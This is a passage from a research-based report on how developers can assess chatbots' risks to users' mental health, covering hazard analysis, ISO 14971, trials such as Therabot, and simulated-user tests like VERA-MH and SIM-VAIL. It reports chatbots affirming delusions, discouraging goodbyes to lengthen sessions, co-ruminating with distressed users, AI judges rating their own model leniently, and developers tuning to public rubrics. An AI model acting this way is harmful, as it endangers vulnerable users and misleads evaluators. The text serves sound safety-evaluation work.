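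FMEA is weakest when harm occurs without any component failing. For example, a user's delusion can grow while a memory feature recalls a conversation perfectly, the model answers warmly and the user enjoys it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to such cases. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA is based on the idea that most accidents in complex software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, rather than a broken component. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes its four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they map who or what controls what, including people, teams and programs. Third, they ask how each control action could become unsafe. Finally, they write scenarios that explain why it might.

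Take the action "respond to a suicidal crisis". STPA gives four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The chatbot doesn't respond to the crisis at all.
- It responds when there is no crisis, and a user who wanted to talk about a bad day gets a hotline number and closes the app.
- It responds too late, after the user has already asked about methods.
- It stops too soon.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues explain in *Beyond Simulations* (2026) that when Ash's safety classifier confirms a risk of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot enters a more closely monitored mode for up to five turns or until the session ends. An analyst would want to know what happens on the sixth turn, or when the user closes and reopens the app.

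*Private Yet Social* (2024) lists FMEA and STPA among the safeguards that researchers have proposed for mental health chatbots. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers a guideline for using STPA on AI systems and argues that it can cover harms other than death and damage to property or the environment. The closest published model for psychological harm is *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), which includes psychological losses and hazards in the first stage of STPA and adds a risk rating for each scenario at the end. A chatbot developer could borrow most of this, although a passenger's fear of a car is much simpler than a user's relationship with a chatbot that develops over months.

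### Rating severity and probability

ISO 14971 distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. The probability of harm is P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm.

Suppose a companion feature has 10 million users a week, of whom 7,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI's figure of 0.07%). The other numbers in this example are invented. If the chatbot treats a delusional belief as fact with 10% of these people, it puts 700 of them in a hazardous situation, so P1 is 7 in 100,000. The feature then harms 35 people a week if one in 20 of those 700 gets worse as a result, or fewer than one if the rate is one in a thousand.

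A developer can estimate P1 from tests and from its traffic. Nobody has a good estimate of P2, because there is little evidence on whether chatbots cause these harms. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* explains that when a manufacturer can't estimate a probability, ISO 14971 requires it to document the possible consequences and use them in deciding what to do. For suicide and psychosis, this means treating the hazard as serious even though no one can estimate the probability of harm.

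Where numbers are lacking, experts sort risks into levels. In van Vroonhoven's example, severity is minor, major, critical or fatal, and probability is improbable, remote, occasional, probable or frequent. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* notes that technical, clinical and regulatory experts should take part in the rating. For a chatbot, the experts would include psychiatrists, who won't always agree with each other.

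The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer has to set its own criteria and put them in the plan at the beginning, which makes it harder to move the threshold after a bad result.

### Choosing controls

The first choice of risk control in ISO 14971 is to design the hazard out, for instance by not storing a certain kind of memory. Protective measures, such as a detector for signs of a crisis, come second. Warnings and instructions come last, for when the other two are not enough. This order seems right for chatbots. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA meeting that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings.

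The table works through a companion feature with long-term memory. It is an illustration, and the ratings are invented.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Severity and probability | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refers to a delusional belief as if it were true | Memory stores "the neighbours are spying on the user" as a fact | Critical, occasional | Store only that the user is worried about the neighbours | Run the same ten-session conversation with memory on and off, and have clinicians score the replies without knowing which is which |
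| The chatbot misses a suicidal crisis that builds over several days | The crisis detector reads only the latest messages | Fatal, remote | Let the detector read earlier sessions, and offer a direct connection to a trained person | Spread warning signs over five sessions and count the crises it misses |
| The user gives up time with friends | Training rewarded long sessions, so the chatbot discourages goodbyes and uses memories to do it | Major, probable | Stop rewarding session length, and train the chatbot to accept a goodbye | Compare time spent with other people in a four-week trial with and without memory |
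| The user is distressed because the companion seems to have forgotten them | An update deletes or misreads stored memories | Major, occasional | Announce changes in advance and let users restore old memories | Reset memory for adult volunteers who agreed to it, and follow them for two weeks |

The controls in the first two rows conflict, because the first makes the chatbot remember less about a troubled user and the second makes the system remember more. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates new risks or affects existing ones, and that check should catch this kind of problem. One solution would be to give the crisis detector the full history and the model that writes the replies only the shortened version. But the company would then hold a sensitive record of its users' worst moments, and that privacy risk needs its own row.

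The manufacturer also has to verify that each control is in place and, separately, that it works. For the crisis message, this requires evidence both that it appears on the screen and that people who see it get help.

The ratings need definitions that fit the size of the product. If "remote" means one in 100,000 users a year, such an event will probably never happen with a device that has 5,000 patients. With a companion feature that has 10 million users, it would happen 100 times a year, and each event in the second row of the table would be a death. A chatbot company should therefore set its criteria in expected numbers of people as well as in rates.

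### What clean tests show about rare failures

Suppose a developer runs n test conversations and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

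After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be 1 in 1,000. A product with a million such conversations a week could fail 1,000 times a week despite a perfect test record. To lower the bound to one failure a week, the developer would need 3 million clean tests. If whoever scores the conversations notices only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 1 in 800 for the same 3,000 tests.

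The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. On the six questions that clinicians considered riskiest, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a direct answer in 13.67% of runs. Almost all of these answers were to a single question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. Without that question, the rate would have been about 0.2%. The 600 runs on these six questions are therefore closer to six independent tests than to 600.

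The other assumption, that the tests resemble real use, is harder to satisfy. A random sample of 3,000 everyday conversations would be representative, but if 0.15% of them involved suicidal planning (OpenAI reports this figure for users, not conversations), the sample would include only four or five such conversations. Even if the chatbot handled all of those well, it could still fail in about half of all such conversations.

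Developers therefore write tests on topics such as suicide and psychosis, and the bound applies only to conversations like the ones they wrote. Real users hint, joke, use slang, and mention a suicide plan in the middle of a question about rent. If the chatbot fails more often in those conversations than in the scripted ones, its true failure rate can be far above 3/n, however many scripted tests developers run.

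Stamatis and colleagues tried to measure the gap between tests and real use by comparing Ash's test results with the 20,000 real conversations that Slingshot screened. Ash gave a direct answer to 11.27% of the suicide questions in the test set. In the real conversations, three cases got no crisis response, and all three concerned self-harm rather than suicide. The comparison is imperfect because the tests ran Ash's model without its separate crisis classifier, and a direct answer to a low-risk question may be fine. Several of the researchers also work for Slingshot. Finding no missed suicide cases is weaker evidence than a sample of 20,000 would normally provide, because only roughly 800 conversations were flagged. Even if all of those had been about suicide, the upper bound on the rate of missed cases would be 3/800, or about 0.4%.

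### Testing with people

Simulated users can't show what a conversation does to a person. Usability engineers start with small studies, watching people use an early version and then revising it. They finish by testing the final design, a step IEC 62366-1 calls summative evaluation, according to the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) asks manufacturers to consider the intended users, uses and places of use.

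Small studies can reveal problems that scores miss. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes work in Hong Kong on a chatbot for people with depression. Users needed at least five exchanges to get past superficial advice, and someone already exhausted might give up before then. Users also found the chatbot's probing questions demanding when it misjudged how ready they were.

Clinical trials come next, and the best-known one involved Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers have been developing since 2019. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that one early version expressed suicidal thoughts and another kept blaming users' problems on their parents. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told the FDA meeting that the team had trained early models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts. The team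 replaced these with dialogues that experts wrote by hand. The trial went ahead only after more than 90% of replies from earlier versions were consistent with good therapeutic practice, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports a trial by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group to chat every day for four weeks, and the group kept access without prompts for another four. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, with the participants' consent. When the app detected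 suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average in the Therabot group, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These percentages compare people with their own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The Therabot group improved significantly more than people on the waiting list in all three conditions. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and the trial can't show whether Therabot works better than some other activity that takes six hours. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the agency's advisers also doubted that waiting lists are ideal for such studies.

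The safety record is at least as relevant to a risk assessment. Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Participants who used the app sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. At that rate, a test with 300 prompts would most likely have found no failures.

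The trial tested Therabot together with a psychologist who read every message, so its results don't carry over to an unsupervised product. The researchers didn't claim that they do. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. In July 2026 Therabot was still in beta testing, with further trials finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

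Other designs come closer to what the developer of a general-purpose chatbot needs. In a trial of Woebot, another mental health chatbot, 160 people used either a version with generative AI or an older rule-based version for two weeks (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*). The versions were meant to be otherwise identical, so any difference in results could be attributed to the generative AI. A company could compare its current chatbot with a planned update in the same way. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to an AI therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires only (*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*), so a trial of a general-purpose product is feasible.

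All these trials are too small to provide much evidence about the worst outcomes. Even if none of 106 Therabot users had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 3% under the 3/n rule. Trials do provide evidence about common effects, such as those on mood, loneliness and attachment, and they let researchers closely examine the moments when something nearly went wrong.

### The ethics of exposing people at risk

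The Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. This protected them, but it also means the trial provides no evidence about the people who worry assessors most. Companies release general-purpose chatbots without such exclusions.

Martin Monperrus and his colleague Stenqvist are developing tests with simulated patients. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, an interview with Frances (2026), they call it "unconscionable to treat the public like experimental guinea pigs". Vulnerable people who are kept out of trials still face untested risks if they can use the chatbot once it is released. In a trial, they would at least have agreed to take part, and someone would be monitoring them.

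Valid consent is difficult to obtain, though. A person who is becoming manic may not be able to weigh the risks, and someone attached to a companion chatbot may agree to anything that keeps it available. Close monitoring could also change what people are willing to type.

A reasonable plan would begin with healthy adults, then include people who have been ill but are now stable, and finally people who are currently ill, with their own clinicians involved. The team would test only versions it expects to be no worse than the current product, decide in advance which events would stop the trial, have staff available at night, and check on participants after they lose access to the chatbot. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* recommends a similar progression from small pilots to larger trials and cites one pilot with 26 adults.

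Children are the hardest group to assess. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the FDA meeting that minors should not use autonomous AI therapy until it has proved safe and effective in adults. The FDA's advisers wanted large, well-controlled trials and the involvement of child psychiatrists. These precautions are sensible for a new therapy product that a company can hold back, but they don't help teenagers who already use general-purpose chatbots. Studying those teenagers carefully may be safer than waiting for results from adults that might not apply to them.

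### Accepting the remaining risk and watching after release

Once the controls are in place, the developer rates every risk again. If a risk is still unacceptable and no further control is practicable, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to weigh it against the product's benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh it, the manufacturer has to change the product or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable groups. Otherwise, van Vroonhoven writes, "development must be abandoned". The possibility of ending up without a product is probably one reason developers have been slow to adopt the procedure voluntarily.

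The manufacturer must also judge all the remaining risks together. Memory, a warm personality and a realistic voice might each pass an assessment on its own, but a lonely user experiences all three at once.

Monitoring has to be ready before the product goes on sale. The manufacturer must actively collect information rather than wait for complaints, including public information about similar products. If delusions are reported among users of one company's chatbot, every other company should reopen its own assessment. However, *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a 2026 study of a chatbot for Parkinson's disease, notes that reviews of health chatbots consistently find that assessment after deployment is missing.

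### Products with many uses and constant updates

A developer could fairly object that a procedure built for insulin pumps doesn't fit a general-purpose chatbot. A pump does one thing and rarely changes, while ChatGPT writes code, plans holidays and comforts the bereaved, and OpenAI can alter its behaviour within hours. The FDA meeting left out general-purpose tools, and Zuckerman warned at the meeting that systems that change constantly are nearly impossible to evaluate.

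An assessor only needs to list the uses of a chatbot that could plausibly damage someone's mental health. Emotional support, companionship, romantic role play, diet advice and very long conversations about a user's grand theory would cover much of that list. Combining these uses with the user profiles gives perhaps a few dozen cases, which a company with thousands of employees can manage.

A chatbot's many uses make its benefits harder to assess. ISO 14971 defines benefit as a positive effect on health or patient care, and most of what people get from ChatGPT is neither. It would be fairer to weigh each hazard against what people would lose if the company removed it than against the chatbot's total benefit, because the convenience of a billion users would always outweigh the harm to a few thousand people who get worse. For example, programmers would lose nothing if the chatbot stopped agreeing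 with users who believe their neighbours are spies.

Frequent change is harder to deal with. The FDA's framework for it, the predetermined change control plan, covers future updates to an algorithm. For a chatbot, the developer could agree in advance which tests each kind of change requires. A reworded system prompt might need only a few hours of automated tests. A change to memory or to the reward signals would need long test conversations and a review by clinicians, and a new companion feature would need a trial with people. The developer would also have to rerun the full set of tests on the finished product at regular intervals.

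An eight-week trial can't be run before every update. By the time the results are in, users will often be talking to a different model, and the developer will have to argue that it is close enough to the one people tested. There is no agreed way to measure that. When a member of the FDA's committee asked how often a continuously changing system should be revalidated, one speaker called for independent bodies to help monitor it, but the FDA's summary doesn't give an interval.

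## How do tests with simulated users work?

When a trial with people would take too long, a company can run a simulation instead. One language model plays a person in distress, the chatbot under test talks to it, and another model grades the conversation. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) estimate in *VERA-MH* that a full test of how one chatbot handles suicide risk costs about $220.

### From persona to score

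Clinicians first write personas for the kinds of people the test should cover. Each persona gives the person's age, circumstances and symptoms, how much danger they are in and how openly they talk about it. The clinicians also write a rubric that describes good and bad responses to such people.

The tester gives a language model one persona as its instructions and connects this simulated user to the chatbot. The simulated user writes a message, the chatbot replies, and the simulated user responds to that reply. A fixed script couldn't do this, because its second message would be the same whatever the chatbot replied. The conversation ends after a set number of turns (one message and one reply each), or earlier if the simulated user gives up. Language models rarely write the same thing twice, so testers run each persona more than once.

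An automated judge then reads each transcript and scores it against the rubric, and the tester combines the scores from all the conversations.

Suppose a persona describes Dana, who is 34, has lost her job and hints at suicidal thoughts without stating them. Dana writes that she hasn't slept properly for weeks, and the chatbot suggests a bedtime routine. She answers that it won't matter much longer and that she has found someone to take her dog. The chatbot says this sounds serious and that it is sorry she feels so low. It gives her the number of a crisis line, encourages her to see a doctor and call her sister, and lists eleven apps, books and websites. Dana says she can't afford a doctor. The chatbot points her to a free clinic, mentions that the crisis line is free too, and wishes her a restful night.

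A judge using the VERA-MH rubric might grade this invented conversation as follows.

| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Best practice | The chatbot treats the remark about the dog as a warning sign |
| Confirms risk | High potential for harm | It never asks Dana whether she is thinking about suicide |
| Guides to human care | Suboptimal but low potential for harm | It names a crisis line, a doctor and a relative, but buries them in a long list |
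| Supportive conversation | Best practice | It acknowledges how she feels without agreeing that things are hopeless |
| Follows AI boundaries | Suboptimal but low potential for harm | It never reminds her that it is an AI |

In this conversation, all of the chatbot's replies are kind, and the last one is useful. Its worst failure is that it never asks a question it should have asked, which a judge can only notice by reading the whole conversation.

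### VERA-MH

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) comes from Spring Health, a US mental health care company, and so far covers only suicide risk. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 10 personas. The current version has 100, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. The no-risk personas show whether a chatbot raises false alarms.

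At first, the language model playing the users did not write like a real chatbot user. It wrote several polished paragraphs, described the user's state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then instructed it to match the persona's style and to leave if the conversation wasn't helping. Many simulated users now end the conversation in apparent frustration.

The judge answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no, on whether the chatbot did something harmful or neglected something important. Within a dimension, the questions are ordered from most to least severe, and the first "yes" determines the rating. A chatbot gets "best practice" only if every answer is "no". Developers can therefore see which behaviour caused a bad rating, but not any further failures in the same dimension.

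The result is a table showing how often the chatbot received each rating on each dimension, with no overall grade. The percentages exclude conversations in which a dimension was not relevant. If 20 of 200 conversations contain no risk to confirm and the chatbot does badly in 45 of the others, its failure rate on that dimension is 45/180, or 25%.

Every test generates new conversations, so a developer can't simply train its model on the right answers. But Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company could tune its model to the personas and rubric, which are public, or publish only its best result.

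Spring Health compared an earlier version of the judge with six of its own licensed clinicians, as Bentley (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. The team simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three clinicians rated each one. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

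As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Comparison | α |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.81 |
| Three other models as judge with the majority rating | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| The four judges with one another | 0.78 |
| The same judge with itself over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The judges did less well on the most important ratings. Most clinicians rated 106 cases as having "high potential for harm", and the judges identified between 82 and 90 of them (77% to 85%), close to the 80% detection rate in the earlier 3/n example.

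Only 1.5% of the clinicians' ratings recorded that a chatbot failed to notice possible risk, but 53.3% recorded that it failed to ask whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe, the same mistake the chatbot made with Dana.

### SIM-VAIL

SIM-VAIL, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of problems in less depth. It combines five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from the conversation. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The user might want the chatbot to agree with a belief, reassure them, offer closeness, help with a risky plan, play down their symptoms or glorify their distress.

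In one test, simulated users with 30 different profiles each talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to 10 turns. Judges scored every turn and every conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of risk, such as reinforcing unhealthy beliefs and encouraging dependence. This produced 82,277 ratings of single turns and 10,530 of whole conversations.

The simulated users were told to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward a failure, but not to ask for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Because these users were adversarial, the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against using the results to estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

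Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. The chatbots did better with simulated healthy adults who had the same six aims, so the aims alone don't explain the failures. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that ordinary supportive behaviour becomes harmful when it fits the user's illness. For example, reassurance helps most people, but it can lead a person with OCD to keep seeking more. They call this a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", which gives SIM-VAIL its name.

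Risk rose over the conversation, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Four patterns were common: conversations stayed safe, got worse gradually, got worse right after the first turn, or recovered. The judge scored each turn without seeing the earlier ones, so the rise doesn't come from the judge reacting to earlier turns. Some of it may come from the simulated users, though, because they planned their messages to lead to a failure.

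To see whether the chatbot's own replies contributed, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more for concerning behaviour. They replaced it with a safer one and continued the conversation from both versions. After the replacement, the chatbot's replies were safer for at least five turns. This experiment supports what Mehta and colleagues inferred from real chat logs, that a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. But the difference was only about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale, so one safer reply helped a little but did not change the course of most conversations.

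### Simulating several weeks of therapy

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* follows simulated patients over a longer period. Its 15 personas all have alcohol use disorder, and each pairs one of five patient types with one of three levels of readiness to change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the patients. Before replying to a message, the model works out how the patient would interpret it and updates ten internal states, such as hopelessness and craving, each rated from 1 to 5. After each session, the model writes a journal of the patient's week and determines whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse or a suicide attempt.

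The researchers compared six conditions. The five chatbots were ChatGPT without special instructions, ChatGPT and Gemini with a prompt for motivational interviewing (a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change), Character.AI's "Psychologist", and a model instructed to be harmful. In the sixth condition, the simulated patients read a US government booklet about drinking. The researchers planned 720 sessions, four for each of 180 pairings, but only 369 took place because simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide.

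Every simulated patient paired with the harmful chatbot quit after one session, which suggests that the simulation can at least detect very bad care. The other five conditions had 30 pairings each.

| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini with counselling prompt | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT with counselling prompt | 362 | 12 | 1 |
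| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The counselling prompt made ChatGPT significantly worse on adverse outcomes. The researchers suspect that playing a therapist weakened the caution the model had learned in training. The differences in suicides were not statistically significant.

The booklet result gives reason to doubt the totals. It amounts to more than 16 adverse outcomes per patient in at most four weeks, and it is hard to believe a real booklet would cause that many. The simulated weeks are probably far more eventful than real ones, so these numbers don't predict what would happen to patients.

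In the transcripts with severe psychological crises, the main problem was co-rumination, in which two people keep going over a problem without looking for a way out. One simulated patient described depression as being trapped in a flooded mine. Character.AI discussed how to move around in the mine until the patient said there was no "me" left.

### Why score whole conversations?

Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that tests should evaluate the whole dialogue. Most mental health tests of chatbots grade a single reply, often the last, but the crises that clinicians and journalists have reported usually developed over days or weeks. A grade for the last reply can't show when the chatbot first agreed with a strange belief or whether it ever corrected itself. Examiners in medical training already assess trainee doctors by watching a whole interview with an actor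 playing the patient.

In SIM-VAIL's recovering conversations, the chatbot makes things worse for several turns but can still end with a good reply. Such conversations can pass a test that checks only the last message.

A test of the last message can also reward the wrong ending, because it will often count a flat refusal as a success. Morrin compares such a refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and on crisis lines a lost connection can interrupt efforts to calm someone down. Nobody has shown that chatbot refusals have the same effect, so this is a reason to test refusals rather than ban them.

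Morrin proposes that testers report how many turns pass before the first high-risk reply and whether the chatbot keeps offering help afterwards. SIM-VAIL stops at 10 turns and VERA-MH's recommended maximum is 30, but the harmful conversations that prompted these tests often run to hundreds of exchanges. Morrin suggests checking short tests against occasional very long ones and against real transcripts. Tests of single replies are still worth running for acute dangers, because one message that explains a suicide method is enough to do harm.

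Even a complete transcript doesn't show the user's state of mind, so Morrin recommends also studying real people. After a short conversation, researchers would ask them how certain they feel and how much they want to continue, then track their sleep and behaviour.

### Do simulated users behave like patients?

Clinicians usually find simulated users fairly realistic. On scales of 1 to 5, they gave SIM-VAIL's users an average of 4.15 and the simulated drinkers 3.77. VERA-MH's users got 3.43 for how they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. SIM-VAIL's raters saw only one message and one reply at a time, which may explain their higher scores. Clinicians who read whole VERA-MH conversations noticed that the users repeated themselves. Spring Health has since changed the simulation so that the users remember what they have said.

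A bigger problem is that the simulated user doesn't always match the persona. In Bentley's study, clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and most of the mismatched ratings were too low. Ratings of how openly the user talked about suicidal thoughts matched only 36.5% of the time. Bentley accepts that this reduces confidence in the test. People who reveal little are the hardest to recognise, and a test meant to include them may not have done so.

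Two language models may also drift together, as in the Reddit-based simulation of delusions. One clinician who reviewed the simulated drinkers complained of a "metaphor argument" in which two AIs had got stuck in a loop. The flooded mine looks a lot like such a loop, which a human patient might have ended by changing the subject or closing the app.

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* answers this objection by arguing that a chatbot that goes along with a simulated delusion can probably do the same with a real one, which is reason enough to hold it back from release. This seems right for the chatbot's replies, but it doesn't support the counts of relapses and suicides, because the model playing the patient made those up.

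The study's simulated patients also answered standard questionnaires, and their answers closely matched their assigned traits (a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness). But the researchers had told the model those traits before it answered, so the result shows that the model can follow a description, which is easier than behaving like a person who fits it.

Belli and colleagues point out that therapists rating the realism of a simulated user may compare it with their own patients, but people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. VERA-MH's personas mainly reflect life in the United States, and a model may fill them out with stereotypes. To limit stereotyping, the personas don't specify race, and the model playing the user never sees the persona's name.

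Weilnhammer and colleagues reply that they designed their simulated users to put chatbots under stress, not to reproduce real patients. That is a fair defence of a test that looks for weaknesses, but a company that wants to know how many users an update will harm needs more evidence. The most useful check would be to run the same judge on real and simulated conversations and see whether it finds the same failures. Bentley proposes work of this kind.

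### Do automated judges inflate scores?

Language models used as judges often score replies differently from human experts, and the size of the difference depends on what they are scoring. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four such judges with three human experts who had psychiatric training. It used 1,000 messages from people seeking support, each with ten replies, one from a human and nine from language models. The experts and each judge scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. That makes 70,000 ratings per judge, which is why the dataset is called MentalAlign-70k.

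The researchers asked both how much higher the judges scored than the experts and whether they put the nine models in a similar order. For the second question they used an intraclass correlation:

ICC = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

Here k is the number of raters, MSR measures how much the models' average scores differ from one another, and MSE measures the disagreement that remains after accounting for each rater's general strictness. A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly on how the models compare.

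| Attribute | Judge's average minus experts' average | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Understanding | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.36 to 0.87 |

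GPT-4o's scores are most inflated for empathy. If a company required an average empathy score of 4.5 before release, the models in this study would have passed with GPT-4o as the judge (4.78) and failed with the experts (3.96). A company can correct for a judge that always scores too high by the same amount if it has enough expert ratings to measure the difference.

The inflation is small for safety, but the judges and experts often disagreed about which models were safer. Badawi and colleagues conclude that safety still needs human oversight. Part of the disagreement is probably due to the narrow range of scores. The experts gave all nine models average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96, so MSR is small and even slight disagreements lower the ICC. Averages also can't show whether a judge catches rare dangerous replies. Because the dataset contains only single replies, it doesn't show how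 judges handle long conversations.

Judges can also favour their own writing. In SIM-VAIL, four judges rated replies from exactly the same model as less concerning than other judges did. This matters because Anthropic models played the user and served as the judge in the original test, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest. It averaged 1.02, against 3.02 for GPT-5 in second place. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.90. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that it was still the safest, which is probably correct, but they compared the new score with the other chatbots' scores from the original test, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Newer models have since replaced all nine chatbots tested.

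More specific questions seem to bring the judge's ratings closer to clinicians'. In the first trial of VERA-MH, the judge used a looser rubric and matched individual clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the dimension, and it tended to be more lenient. Agreement improved after Spring Health broke the rubric into narrow questions, but the company also trained its clinicians more thoroughly, which may explain part of the improvement.

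### How often do clinicians disagree?

A judge can only be as good as the human ratings that testers check it against, and these vary a lot. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies using the same instructions and a calibrated rubric. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the topics on which safety testers most need clear answers.

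Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different views of how much risk to tolerate and how firmly a chatbot should tell people what to do, not because they were careless. Adding raters would not remove these differences, and a majority vote would favour whichever view happened to be more common among the raters.

Doctors also disagreed about SIM-VAIL's conversations. Twenty-seven of them rated how concerning individual replies were, and two doctors' ratings of the same replies correlated at only 0.41. The judge's ratings correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, so Weilnhammer and colleagues consider the judge at least as reliable as another doctor.

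A rough calculation supports them. Suppose each doctor's rating is the average opinion of all doctors plus some independent error. A single doctor's ratings would then have a correlation of √0.41, or about 0.64, with that average opinion, and the judge's would have a correlation of 0.49/0.64, or about 0.77. The judge would match the average opinion better than one doctor would, though still far from perfectly. If doctors share blind spots, their average opinion could also be wrong. Only ten of the 27 doctors named their specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

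Agreement among VERA-MH's clinicians was much higher, at 0.77, but they all worked for one company, trained together and received feedback between batches. Bentley acknowledges that this may have raised the figure and that other clinicians might agree less. Even in this group, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a different answer to one question can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

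Some researchers deal with disagreement before they test the judge. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinicians helped define the criteria for replies to users showing psychosis. The researchers then checked how consistently people applied those criteria and built a set of consensus ratings. This gives the judge a clearer standard to meet, but someone still has to choose the criteria. A company that uses such a test to block launches should publish its rubric and say which clinical approach it follows, so that clinicians who would have chosen differently can object.

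## What have outside evaluators found in the chatbots people use?

Between August and October 2026, three groups outside the AI companies published large tests of chatbots that people were already using. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies AI behaviour, simulated conversations with people in crisis. A team led by Jared Moore at Stanford University replayed real conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

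### Simulated crises

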